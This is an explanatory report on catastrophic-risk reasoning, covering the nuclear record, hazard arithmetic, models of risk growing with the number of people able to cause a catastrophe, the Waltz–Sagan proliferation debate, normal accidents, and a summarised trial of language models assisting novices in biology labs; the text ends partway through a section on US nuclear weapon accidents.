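# Accidents with Powerful Technologies and the Limits of Extrapolating from the Nuclear Record

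## What is the dispute about?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some take more than eighty years without use as evidence that governments can manage a very dangerous technology more or less indefinitely. Others think the world has been lucky and expect the luck to run out, sooner if more states or groups acquire weapons of comparable power. The disagreement matters beyond nuclear policy because people also cite the nuclear record as a precedent for how the next dangerous technology will turn out.

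Two former US secretaries of defense stated the opposing views starkly. James Schlesinger, who served under Nixon and Ford, said in a 2009 interview that the United States would need a strong deterrent (the threat of nuclear retaliation against an attacker) for decades at least, and in his judgment "more or less in perpetuity". In the same passage, quoted in RealClearWorld's *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World* (2009), he compared the abolition of nuclear weapons to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the interwar treaty that renounced war. Robert McNamara ran the Pentagon during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and the United States prepared to attack the island. In Errol Morris's film *The Fog of War*, he said the crisis had taught him that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations".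 McNamara (2003) included nearly the same sentence in a written list of his lessons.

In Hellman and Cerf's *An existential discussion* (2021), the cryptographer Martin Hellman set these two statements side by side and complained that nobody can tell who is right while both sides speak in generalities. Schlesinger was talking about what the United States would need, and Hellman inferred from this that Schlesinger found the risk acceptable. McNamara predicted an outcome but gave no date. The two statements are compatible, since someone could believe both that the United States will always need its deterrent and that the deterrent will one day fail.

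Writers still disagree about whether deterrence or luck kept the peace during the Cold War. Rodríguez Cuadros (2026), in *El poder nuclear y la correlación de fuerzas en el mundo actual*, writes that the balance of terror worked from 1945 to 1989, despite the Cuban missile crisis. The Progressive's *Scrap Nukes Before Our Luck Runs Out* (2026) attributes the same peace to luck, quoting McNamara's "We lucked out". McNamara himself did not credit luck alone. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he called Cuba the best-managed crisis since the Second World War, then added that "we were also lucky".

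### The record in brief

The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. By the end of that year, the Hiroshima bomb had killed 140,000 people and the Nagasaki bomb 70,000, according to *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (Yamaguchi, 2026). No other state had the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), and had shrunk to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. Russia and the United States own about 86 percent of these. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that about 9,745 of the warheads are in military stockpiles for potential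 use and that between 2,100 and 2,200 are on missiles at high alert. The total still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The stockpiles available for use grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025.

A count that runs "since 1945" starts just after the only two uses of nuclear weapons in war. If it started a week earlier, it would include a nuclear war. Leaving that war out is reasonable because Japan could not retaliate in kind, so the case may be a poor guide to a world in which several hostile states can. But this is a judgment about the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which someone takes a frequency to apply to a new case. For the risk of nuclear war, one reference class is all the years since 1949, and another is all the crises between nuclear-armed states.

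A *holder* is a person, group or state able to set off the catastrophe, such as France. A *near miss* is an event that went part of the way towards a catastrophe and stopped. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, recounts perhaps the most serious one. During the Cuban crisis, American ships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo for launch. Soviet procedure required the consent of three officers. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow. The public learned of this only in 2002. The episode also complicates the count of holders, because for a few hours the three officers may have been holders along with their government.

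### How a yearly risk adds up

The *hazard rate* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. If nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of breaking out in the coming year, the hazard rate is 1 percent a year. The *cumulative hazard*, written H, is the hazard rate summed over a whole period, so 1 percent a year for 85 years gives an H of 0.85.

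H is not itself a probability, and over a long enough period it passes 1. To get a probability one uses the rule that the chance of getting through the period is exp(-H):

exp(-0.85) ≈ 0.43

The chance of at least one catastrophe in 85 years is therefore about 57 percent. Multiplying year by year gives the same result. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99, so the chance of getting through 85 is 0.99 to the 85th power, or about 0.43. Adding up the yearly risks would give 85 percent, which is too high because it counts some histories more than once. For example, it counts a history with wars in both its tenth and fiftieth years twice.

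One percent a year is a convenient figure for illustration, and it is also Hellman's order-of-magnitude estimate for full-scale nuclear war. Smaller risks also add up, but more slowly. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, uses 1 in 1,000 a year, which comes to about 8 percent over 85 years and 63 percent over a thousand years.

All these calculations assume that the rate is fixed and known, and their results depend heavily on both assumptions. Suppose the rate is fixed but unknown, and is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent a year. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of catastrophe within 85 years drops from 57 percent to about 44 percent, the average of an 8 percent chance and an 80 percent chance.

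Scouras (2019) states in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that even a very low yearly risk leads to near certainty over enough years, provided that the risk does not decrease. If the rate began at 1 percent and fell smoothly, halving every ten years, the cumulative hazard H would never exceed about 0.14, and the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be about 13 percent. McNamara's "will" therefore requires H to grow without limit. Schlesinger's perpetuity is survivable only if the hazard rate keeps falling towards zero, fast enough to keep H bounded.

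### A detonation, a war, and the end of the species

"The risk of nuclear war" can mean at least three different risks, and writers slide between them.

The mildest outcome is a single nuclear detonation. Scouras defines nuclear use as the intentional or accidental detonation of one or more weapons anywhere in the world, excluding tests. He defines it this broadly because any use could draw in the major nuclear states. A terrorist bomb in one city would count, as would a demonstration shot that killed almost nobody.

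By contrast, a large nuclear war, in which states destroy many of each other's cities, might kill billions of people. This is clearly what McNamara meant when he spoke of destroying nations. A regional war would fall somewhere between the two.

Scouras reviews the ways people since 1942 have proposed that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction: a bomb that ignites the atmosphere, worldwide fallout, the loss of the ozone layer, and nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and agriculture fails. He concludes that there is no credible scenario in which nobody survives. That is a strong claim given his own view that the effects of nuclear winter are highly uncertain and that researchers can at best put lower bounds on the consequences of a nuclear war. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who wants to move from "catastrophe" to "extinction", and the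 two need separate estimates.

Published estimates of nuclear risk can be hard to compare because they cover different events and use different units. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a mean of 29 percent. Scouras thinks little of that mean, and in any case it refers to a single explosion, not a war between Russia and the United States. Scouras also lists Richard Garwin's estimate that terrorists had a 10 to 20 percent chance *per year* of exploding a nuclear bomb in an American or European city, and John Mueller's estimate of less than one in a million *per attempt*. Comparing these two estimates requires knowing how many attempts terrorists make in a year.

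### Accident and intention

In deliberate use, a leader decides that his country will be better off after using the weapon than before. Bunn lists several possible motives, including striking before an attack the leader believes is coming, saving a regime from defeat, and frightening an opponent into giving way.

The term "accident" here includes a bomb that explodes unintentionally, a launch by people who lack the authority, and a launch that a government orders because a warning system has reported missiles that do not exist. In the last case the order is deliberate, but the belief behind it is mistaken. During the Cold War, American planners worried most about a massive surprise attack. Scouras argues that the close calls, false alarms and misunderstandings that have since come to light were arguably more likely to have led to nuclear use than any calculation that it would be advantageous.

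A crisis mixes accident and decision. Savitsky's order was intentional, but by Hellman and Cerf's account, the last he had heard before submerging was that a world war seemed imminent, and the Americans attacking him did not know that he had a nuclear torpedo. The episode seems to be both an accident and a decision, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had planned it. Leaders also sometimes raise the risk of an accident on purpose. Bunn notes that during the Berlin crisis of 1961 the American president directed an option meant to "visibly increase the risk of nuclear war", which makes sense as a threat only if leaders might really lose control of events.

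For this reason Bunn treats nuclear use as the end of a path that runs from peace through crisis and conflict, with separate work to do at each step. The submarine case fits neither "accident" nor "attack" well, so statistics that sort every case into one or the other will misrepresent it.

### All or nothing

Much of the argument over the nuclear record is all-or-nothing in one of two senses, and a person can make either mistake without making the other.

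One way of counting gives each year a 1 if there was a nuclear war and a 0 if there was not, so every year since 1945 gets a 0. This treats 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the same as a quiet year in the 1990s. The method discards a lot of information, but it has the advantage that everyone agrees on whether a war took place, whereas people who have read the same documents disagree about how close a near miss came.

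The other is a way of concluding that allows only two verdicts, "safe" and "doomed". Vinton Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet's protocols, argues against "safe" by repeating an analogy of Hellman's. A man in an explosive vest sits down beside you and explains that he is no suicide bomber, since the two buttons are in Washington and Moscow. Nobody would stay in the seat just because the vest had not gone off so far. By the arithmetic above, a world with a 1 percent yearly risk still has a 43 percent chance of getting through 85 years without a catastrophe. "Doomed" is no better supported. At a fixed risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after 69 years, and at 0.01 percent it does so after about 6,900. Disaster is "certain eventually" in both cases, but the two risks call for very different policies.

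Cerf would rather not use the numbers. He thinks people can twist them to support any conclusion, and that any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable anyway. But no available policy eliminates the risk. Scouras points out that cutting arsenals might make a war less destructive but more likely, so even a government that finds every risk unacceptable has to ask which risk is smaller.

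One question is whether the record supports a high or a low estimate of the risk. Another is whether a single fixed risk per year fits the record at all. The second question affects the first because, if the risk in October 1962 was many times the risk in a quiet year, an average over the whole period may be a poor guide to any particular year, including the next one.

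## Why would more holders mean more accidents?

So far this report has treated the yearly risk as a single number for the whole world. That risk comes from particular people and governments, each of whom might set off the catastrophe in a given year. If each of them adds a little risk, a world with more of them is more dangerous, even if none of them is wicked or unusually careless. This is why some people expect more accidents as powerful technologies spread. The algebra is short and hard to dispute, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use and whether the assumptions hold.

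### From one holder to many

Let E be the number of holders and P the yearly chance that any one of them sets off the catastrophe. A single holder gets through the year without doing so with probability 1 - P. If the holders are independent, all of them get through it with probability (1 - P)^E, so the chance of at least one trigger in the year is

1 - (1 - P)^E

Suppose P is 0.1 percent. With nine holders the chance of a trigger is about 0.9 percent a year, with a hundred it is 9.5 percent, and with a thousand it is 63 percent. As long as this chance is small, it is roughly E times P, so doubling the number of holders roughly doubles it.

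Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extended this to many years. The chance of getting through y years is

C(y) = (1 - P)^(Ey)

Setting C(y) to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, the point by which half of all such civilizations would have ended:

y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 - P)) ≈ 0.7 / (EP)

This is the constant-hazard model again, with a hazard rate of about EP a year and a cumulative hazard H of about EPy. H depends on E and y only through their product, so a thousand holders for one year are as dangerous as one holder for a thousand years. If a small risk adds up over centuries, then on the same assumptions it also adds up over holders.

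Sotos had biotechnology in mind, particularly the possibility that someone makes a pathogen able to end civilization. Nobody knows how many people could do this, so as a proxy for E he used the number of people who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. That number was roughly 180,000, according to PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The table below shows the results for three values of P, and its last column applies the same formula to the eleven years from 2015 to 2026.

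| Yearly chance per holder (P) | Hazard rate (EP) | Median survival time | Chance of getting through eleven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.18 a year | about 4 years | 14% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.018 a year | about 39 years | 82% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0018 a year | about 390 years | 98% |

One in a million looks a little too high, since a world with that risk would probably not have lasted until now. The other two values both fit the same eleven years well, although one implies ten times the risk of the other. Even the evidence against one in a million is weak, because researchers may not yet have been able to make such a pathogen, in which case the true E was close to zero throughout.

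The proxy is also rough. It might count a statistician who has five papers on genetic techniques but has never handled a virus, and it would miss a skilled technician who publishes nothing. Since the median is inversely proportional to E, a tenfold error in the count has the same effect as a tenfold error in P. But P is much less certain than E, which can at least be estimated by counting authors.

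The mathematician Joshua Cooper made a similar argument before Sotos. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), he argued that every species that reaches space will also learn to engineer its own genetics, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. He offered this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy that seems to have room for many. Even a small risk per holder could end a civilization quickly by astronomical standards. For illustration, a mean lifetime of 8,000 years at a constant hazard means a 0.0125 percent risk each year. With 180,000 holders, that requires a P of only about 1 in 1.4 billion.

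Sotos also proposed his model as an answer to the Fermi paradox. In the model, half of the remaining civilizations die out in each median survival time, so after 80 such periods only about one in 10^24 would be left (2^80 is about 10^24). But our failure to detect other civilizations has many possible explanations, including that life rarely starts, so it adds little to Cooper's case or to Sotos's.

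### Error and terror

Most fears about dangerous technology in many hands concern malice. The astronomer Martin Rees distinguishes *terror*, which is intended harm, from *error*, which is the same harm done by mistake. He was worried enough about both to bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020, according to The Independent's review of his book, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*.

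The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), a joint article, sets out their disagreement. Pinker argues that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He adds that elaborate plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees replies that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

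Pinker's argument gives a good reason to think terrorism is unlikely. It multiplies a small number of people by a small fraction, and the product might well be less than one person. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because they require no motive and a competent scientist with a well-equipped laboratory already has the skill.

Torres, in *Error and Terror*, argues that error may be a greater danger than terror. Anyone able to cause the catastrophe on purpose could also cause it by accident, so the people who might err include all the possible terrorists and everybody else with access. Torres imagines a world of ten billion morally good people, 500 of whom have a "doomsday button" on their phones. Each of the 500 has a 1 percent chance of pressing it by mistake in a decade. The chance that nobody presses it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so the world has about a 99 percent chance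 of ending within ten years. In another version, all ten billion people have the button, and each has a 0.000001 percent chance of pressing it during the century. The expected number of presses is then 100, and the chance of none is about e^-100.

The arithmetic is right, and it shows that good intentions are not enough. Whether the danger is realistic depends on the 1 percent figure, which Torres calls "incredibly small". Spread over a decade, it is about 0.1 percent a year, a thousand times the highest value of P in the table above. That would be a frightening error rate for a person whose single mistake ends the world, and it should lead someone to redesign the button.

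Torres also quotes Rees's image of "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine". Real accidents underlie this worry. Rees and Pinker mention Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, which began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey. The outbreak was serious for farmers but caused nowhere near a million human casualties.

The bet proved hard to settle. Covid-19 killed far more than a million people, but Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics. In January 2021 he and Pinker agreed that they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, so they put off the decision. The bet was still open in December 2024, when Ridley (2024) reported that it would be settled at the end of the month, with Rees expected to pay, which Ridley thought was wrong. With pathogens, people can disagree for years about whether one of the largest disasters of the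 century was an accident, whereas nobody disputes whether a nuclear war has happened.

### The most optimistic holder decides

A holder can also cause a disaster by deliberately doing something they believe is beneficial. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty nations that can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would be a mistake. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone.

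In their model, every agent wants the common good. An initiative has a true value, and each agent estimates it with some random error, then acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the initiative goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a property's value tends to buy it.

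If p is the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful act to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 - (1 - p)^N. This is the same expression as before, except that p is now a chance per decision instead of per year. Suppose the act's true value is -1 and the agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16 percent chance of getting the sign wrong, and with four agents the chance that someone acts is about 50 percent. Even with more accurate agents, the risk can be high if there are enough of them. If twenty holders each have only a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging an act to be safe, the chance that at least one of them acts is 64 percent.

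The curse can also increase the number of holders. Bostrom and colleagues recall that until the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep the secret. The staff of an American magazine then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and should end, even if that helped other countries get the bomb.

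Holders can protect themselves in several ways. They can share their information before deciding. A holder who cannot talk to the others can consider what the act is likely to be worth given that everyone else has declined to do it, and require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold is zero for a lone holder, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Holders can also leave the decision to the group. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

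The obvious objection is that history seems to favor the people who went ahead anyway. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is not at all clear that following their advice would have done more good than harm in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may simply remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that encouraging it helped.

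One great success can justify many failed experiments, provided that society survives the failures. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Australia survived the damage, but no later success could make up for an experiment that released a pathogen and ended civilization.

### Where the formula could go wrong

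The formula assumes that holders make errors independently. If the twenty holders with a 5 percent chance of error each all rely on the same safety study, so that either all of them are wrong or none is, the chance that at least one acts is 5 percent, not 64. If instead exactly one of them is always wrong but nobody knows which, the chance is 100 percent. Scientists read the same journals and learn from the same teachers, so their mistakes probably overlap, in which case the formula overstates the risk for a given P.

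With nuclear weapons, independence fails in a more basic way, because a government's chance of starting a nuclear war depends on whom it is facing. Two nuclear states make one pair that could fight, and nine make 36, though most of these pairs have no dispute serious enough for war. More holders could therefore raise each holder's P, but they could also lower it, since a state that expects retaliation has a reason to hold back. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only when a single state had them, which suggests that the risk doesn't depend only on the number of holders.

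The assumption that every holder has the same P matters less than it seems. When the individual risks are small, the chance of getting through a year without an accident is very nearly exp(-S), where S is the sum of the individual risks, however they are distributed. A world in which 180,000 researchers each have a P of 1 in 10 million is as dangerous as one in which 18 of them have a P of 1 in 1,000 and the rest pose no risk. The distribution does affect the remedy, because finding the 18 is the sensible policy in the second world, while only better equipment and procedures for everyone will help in the first.

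The total risk also depends on who the additional holders are. If they are less prepared than the existing holders, it grows faster than E. If they can borrow tested equipment and procedures, it may grow more slowly. P may also fall as holders gain experience. Uncertainty about P is a separate problem from variation in P between holders, and it changes what one should conclude from a record without accidents.

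Sotos's formula also assumes that every trigger leads to a catastrophe. If only a fraction f of triggers do, the hazard rate is fEP and the median survival time becomes 0.7/(fEP). If f is one in a hundred, the 39 years in the table become 3,900. Vaccines are one real defense against pathogens, and those for Covid-19 arrived within a year, which Rees and Pinker rank among the great achievements of science. Torres lists more speculative protections, including technologies designed so that accidents stay small, a high-tech "immune system" against runaway nanomachines, and much closer surveillance, by the state or by citizens watching each other. But a defense that works against an ordinary outbreak may not work against an engineered one, and the worst pathogen that Rees and Pinker describe would spread for a long time before it caused symptoms.

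Another difficulty is that the probability of catastrophe could be extremely small. *Exaggerating the risks*, an essay critical of the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of biological risk, points out that people who worry about catastrophe tend to consider probabilities like one in a hundred or one in 100,000, when the true figure could be 10^-10, 10^-20 or less. For example, it says nobody believes that 10,000 repeats of the Covid-19 pandemic would include even one existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. If P were 10^-20, ten billion holders would have a median survival time of seven billion years.

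The central weakness in the argument from many holders seems to be that large numbers of people make a small risk large only if the risk is not *too* small, and neither Sotos's formula nor Torres's buttons can show that it isn't. But the claim that P is astronomically small needs an argument too. Covid-19 was not an engineered pathogen, so we can infer little from 10,000 repeats of it about what a designed one would do. As with nuclear war, a release that kills a million people and one that kills everybody need separate estimates.

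### Presidents and postdocs

Sotos sets E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, presumably counting only the leaders of the United States and Russia. Dividing a yearly risk of 1 percent equally between them gives each a P of 0.5 percent and leaves the median survival time at about 70 years. These figures are disputable but not absurd.

If P stays at 0.5 percent and E rises to 180,000, EP becomes 900 a year. The median survival time falls to just under seven hours, and the chance of surviving a single year is about 1 in 10^392. The world has survived decades of laboratory work, so researchers' P must be far lower than a president's. For the world to have had a 50 percent chance of surviving from 2015 to 2026, P would have to be about 14,000 times smaller than 0.5 percent.

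This is because "holder" now means something different. A president has finished weapons, subordinates who will launch them within minutes, and an adversary who might launch first. A researcher has training that might contribute to a weapon after much more work, and rarely has a reason to do that work. P combines the chance that a person tries or blunders, the chance that they are capable of it, and the chance that it succeeds. All three differ between a president and a researcher.

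The nuclear record also can't show that P is low enough for biotechnology to be safe. Two leaders from 1949 to 2026 amount to about 154 holder-years, and 180,000 researchers pass that total in less than eight hours. Measured in holder-years, the nuclear record is far too short to rule out values of P that would be tolerable with two holders but disastrous with 180,000, so an estimate for biotechnology has to come from evidence about that field.

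### Access is not ability

E also needs careful counting, because not everyone who can buy the equipment or read the instructions belongs in it. Some writers have predicted that amateurs would soon be creating new organisms in their garages. But *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as a "myth" the idea that the do-it-yourself biology community could offer would-be bioterrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. People now worry more about large language models, which do very well on written tests of biological knowledge and might be able to coach a beginner.

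Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone on tasks that together modeled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

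Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. People with the models did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

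In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with language models would finish. Planners who based a pandemic policy on these forecasts would have overestimated both how many novices could do the work and how much the models would help.

The trial has serious limits, some of which could lead readers to underestimate the danger and others to overestimate it. It was too small to detect effects reliably when success rates were so low. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The participants also had an easier task than someone working alone in secret, because the laboratory was already equipped, they did not have to acquire materials, and the researchers had separated the tasks and simplified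 some of them. Completing those tasks therefore does not show that someone could make a virus from start to finish. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2025, many participants used them clumsily after four hours of training, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for the most advanced systems.

When estimating E, the low success rate matters more than the difference between the groups. About 94 percent of the novices did not finish, even with a working laboratory and eight weeks of paid time, so a count of everyone with access would have overstated the number of capable people many times over. If language models multiplied the number of capable people by 1.4, a median survival time of 39 years would fall to about 28. However, we cannot infer from the trial how much the same models would help the 180,000 researchers in Sotos's count, who already have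 the training the novices lacked.

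## Do holders learn to handle a technology before it spreads?

As a technology spreads, the number of holders, E, rises, but the risk from each holder, P, may fall because people get better at *handling* the technology. Handling means the devices, procedures, training and institutions that prevent accidental harm. Whether the world gets safer depends on whether E or P changes faster.

Suppose E grows by 7 percent a year. If P falls by 5 percent a year, the risk is multiplied each year by 1.07 × 0.95, or about 1.017, and doubles in about 42 years, even though every holder becomes more careful every year. If P falls by 10 percent a year, the factor is 1.07 × 0.90, or 0.963, and the risk halves in about 18 years. The risk stays constant if P falls by about 6.5 percent a year.

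If the risk starts at 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 85 years is about 84 percent in the first case, 23 percent in the second, and 57 percent if the risk stays constant. In the second case, the cumulative hazard H never exceeds about 0.27, so the chance that a catastrophe *ever* happens is about 24 percent.

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. The number of nuclear states grew from two in 1949 to nine today, or about 2 percent a year, so P had to fall by only about 2 percent a year to keep the total constant. If the number of holders of a technology doubled every two years, P would have to fall by 29 percent a year.

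The total also depends on whose P falls. Suppose two experienced holders each have a P of 0.1 percent and a newcomer arrives with a P of 1 percent. The total rises from 0.2 to 1.2 percent, and the first two cannot bring it below 1 percent however careful they become.

### Waltz and Sagan on new nuclear states

The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan spent years arguing over whether new nuclear states would be careful. In their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz maintains that "more may be better" and Sagan that "more will be worse".

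Waltz's main premise is that fear of retaliation makes any holder careful. In an earlier paper, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981), he argues that states act carelessly when they expect to lose little in a war. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s on little information because they expected an easy victory. Kennedy and Khrushchev were far more cautious over Cuba, since either could have lost everything. Waltz sees no reason why the next nuclear states would think differently, and he finds it odd that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an unhappy nuclear future".

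Sagan (2001) objects in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* that military organizations and civilian bureaucracies, not states, control nuclear weapons, and that they have their own interests and habits. He does not claim that new nuclear states are irrational. Officers are more likely than civilians to think that war is inevitable in the long run, they prefer to attack, and they pay less attention to the political consequences, so they are more inclined to strike a rival before it grows stronger. General Nathan Twining, the chief of staff of the US Air Force, recommended such an attack on the Soviet Union, which Eisenhower rejected in 1954.

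Sagan finds the same pattern in India, which has strict civilian control of the military. In the winter of 1986–87, the Indian army held an exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border, with an estimated 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Sagan argues that the Indian army chief hoped to provoke Pakistan into a response that would justify destroying its nuclear program. Historians had generally treated the resulting crisis as a misunderstanding. Sagan's evidence is an account from one of the army chief's associates and the memoir of another commander, who wrote that the prime minister knew nothing of the plan. This evidence is suggestive but hardly conclusive. Civilians prevailed in both countries, which gives Waltz's argument some support.

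Waltz also holds that nuclear weapons limit what a state can hope to win, because large gains invite retaliation and small ones are not worth the risk. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces occupied positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. More than 1,000 soldiers died in the fighting that followed. Sagan cites the war as evidence against another scholar's claim that nuclear states never fight each other. Waltz made the weaker claim that war remained possible but states would draw back from it. India kept its forces on its own side of the line and Pakistan withdrew, as Waltz would predict. But according to Sagan, Pakistani officers had assured their government that there was no chance of a full-scale war, while India was preparing to escalate.

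Retaliation can deter only if some weapons would survive a first strike. A government that understands this should hide or protect its weapons, but Sagan shows how military routines can leave them exposed. The Soviet navy sent messages, many of them unencrypted, about its missile submarines through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk. A sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor near the cable, and an American submarine crew found it and tapped it. The Soviet general staff kept using the cable until a spy told Moscow about the tap. Sagan argues that organizations tend to learn only after failures, so a practice that seems to work can stay dangerous for years.

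Perhaps Sagan's most telling example is a Soviet mistake that Pakistan repeated decades later. American analysts located Soviet missile silos partly by the wide curves in the roads leading to them, which construction crews had built so that long missiles could get through. Pakistani crews gave away the location of secret missiles at Sargodha by building the same kind of road. One would expect new holders to repeat such mistakes when military secrecy keeps them from learning about earlier ones.

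The remaining premise is that nuclear weapons are unlikely to spread faster than new owners can adjust to them, which Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, lists among Waltz's claims. Waltz called the slow spread "fortunate", and he was right about the speed. He counted seven nuclear states in 1981, and 45 years later there are nine. Sagan's examples give more reason to doubt that new owners will adjust, because an organization may have years to do so and still not change until something goes wrong.

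The two arguments are partly about different risks. Waltz gives a good reason to think that a new holder will rarely start a nuclear war on purpose, while Sagan gives reasons to think that its organizations will make dangerous mistakes. P includes both risks, so it could fall because deliberate war is rare and still be too high because of mistakes. Waltz's prediction is also harder to defend, because it has to hold for every pair of hostile nuclear states, and one clear failure could outweigh all the successes.

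### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

Even a president who is terrified of nuclear war cannot correct a fault that nobody has thought of. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station.

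Two properties make a system prone to this. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that its parts can affect each other in ways nobody can fully predict. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that there is little time or slack to stop a process once it has begun. In a complex but loosely coupled system, small failures are common and people usually have time to contain them. If the system is also tightly coupled, one failure causes another before anyone can intervene. Engineers usually respond by adding backups and alarms, but these make the system more complex and can create new ways for it to fail.

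Sagan gives an example from October 1962. Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had ten silos for test missiles. When the Cuban missile crisis began, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the missiles and aimed them at the communist bloc. On October 26 officers launched the tenth on a test flight over the Pacific, because it was already scheduled. Each decision made sense alone, but nobody had considered that the Soviet Union might detect the alert at the base and mistake the launch for an attack.

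Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying *high-reliability organizations*, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. The leaders of these organizations put safety first, staff train constantly, and people check each other's work. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can halt flight operations. If the Berkeley group is right, a determined organization can greatly reduce P without simplifying its technology.

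The comparison with carrier crews is weaker for nuclear war because those crews land aircraft thousands of times a year and can learn from each bad landing. Nuclear crews rehearse, but they cannot learn from experience how the whole system would behave during a real attack. The Berkeley researchers also chose organizations with good records, so we cannot tell from their cases how many others adopted the same practices and had accidents anyway.

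Perrow's theory has the opposite problem, because its defenders can explain any long record without a catastrophe by saying that one has not happened yet. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear command, which should be a hard case for Perrow because the military had ample money and strong reasons to be careful. He found many close calls and sided mostly with Perrow. Defenders of the Berkeley view can answer that none of those close calls led to a nuclear explosion.

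### Thirty-two accidents

The US Department of Defense lists 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In most of them an aircraft crashed, burned or lost its bombs. None caused a nuclear explosion, partly because the crews in many of the early accidents had not installed the capsule of nuclear material that the bomb needed to produce one.

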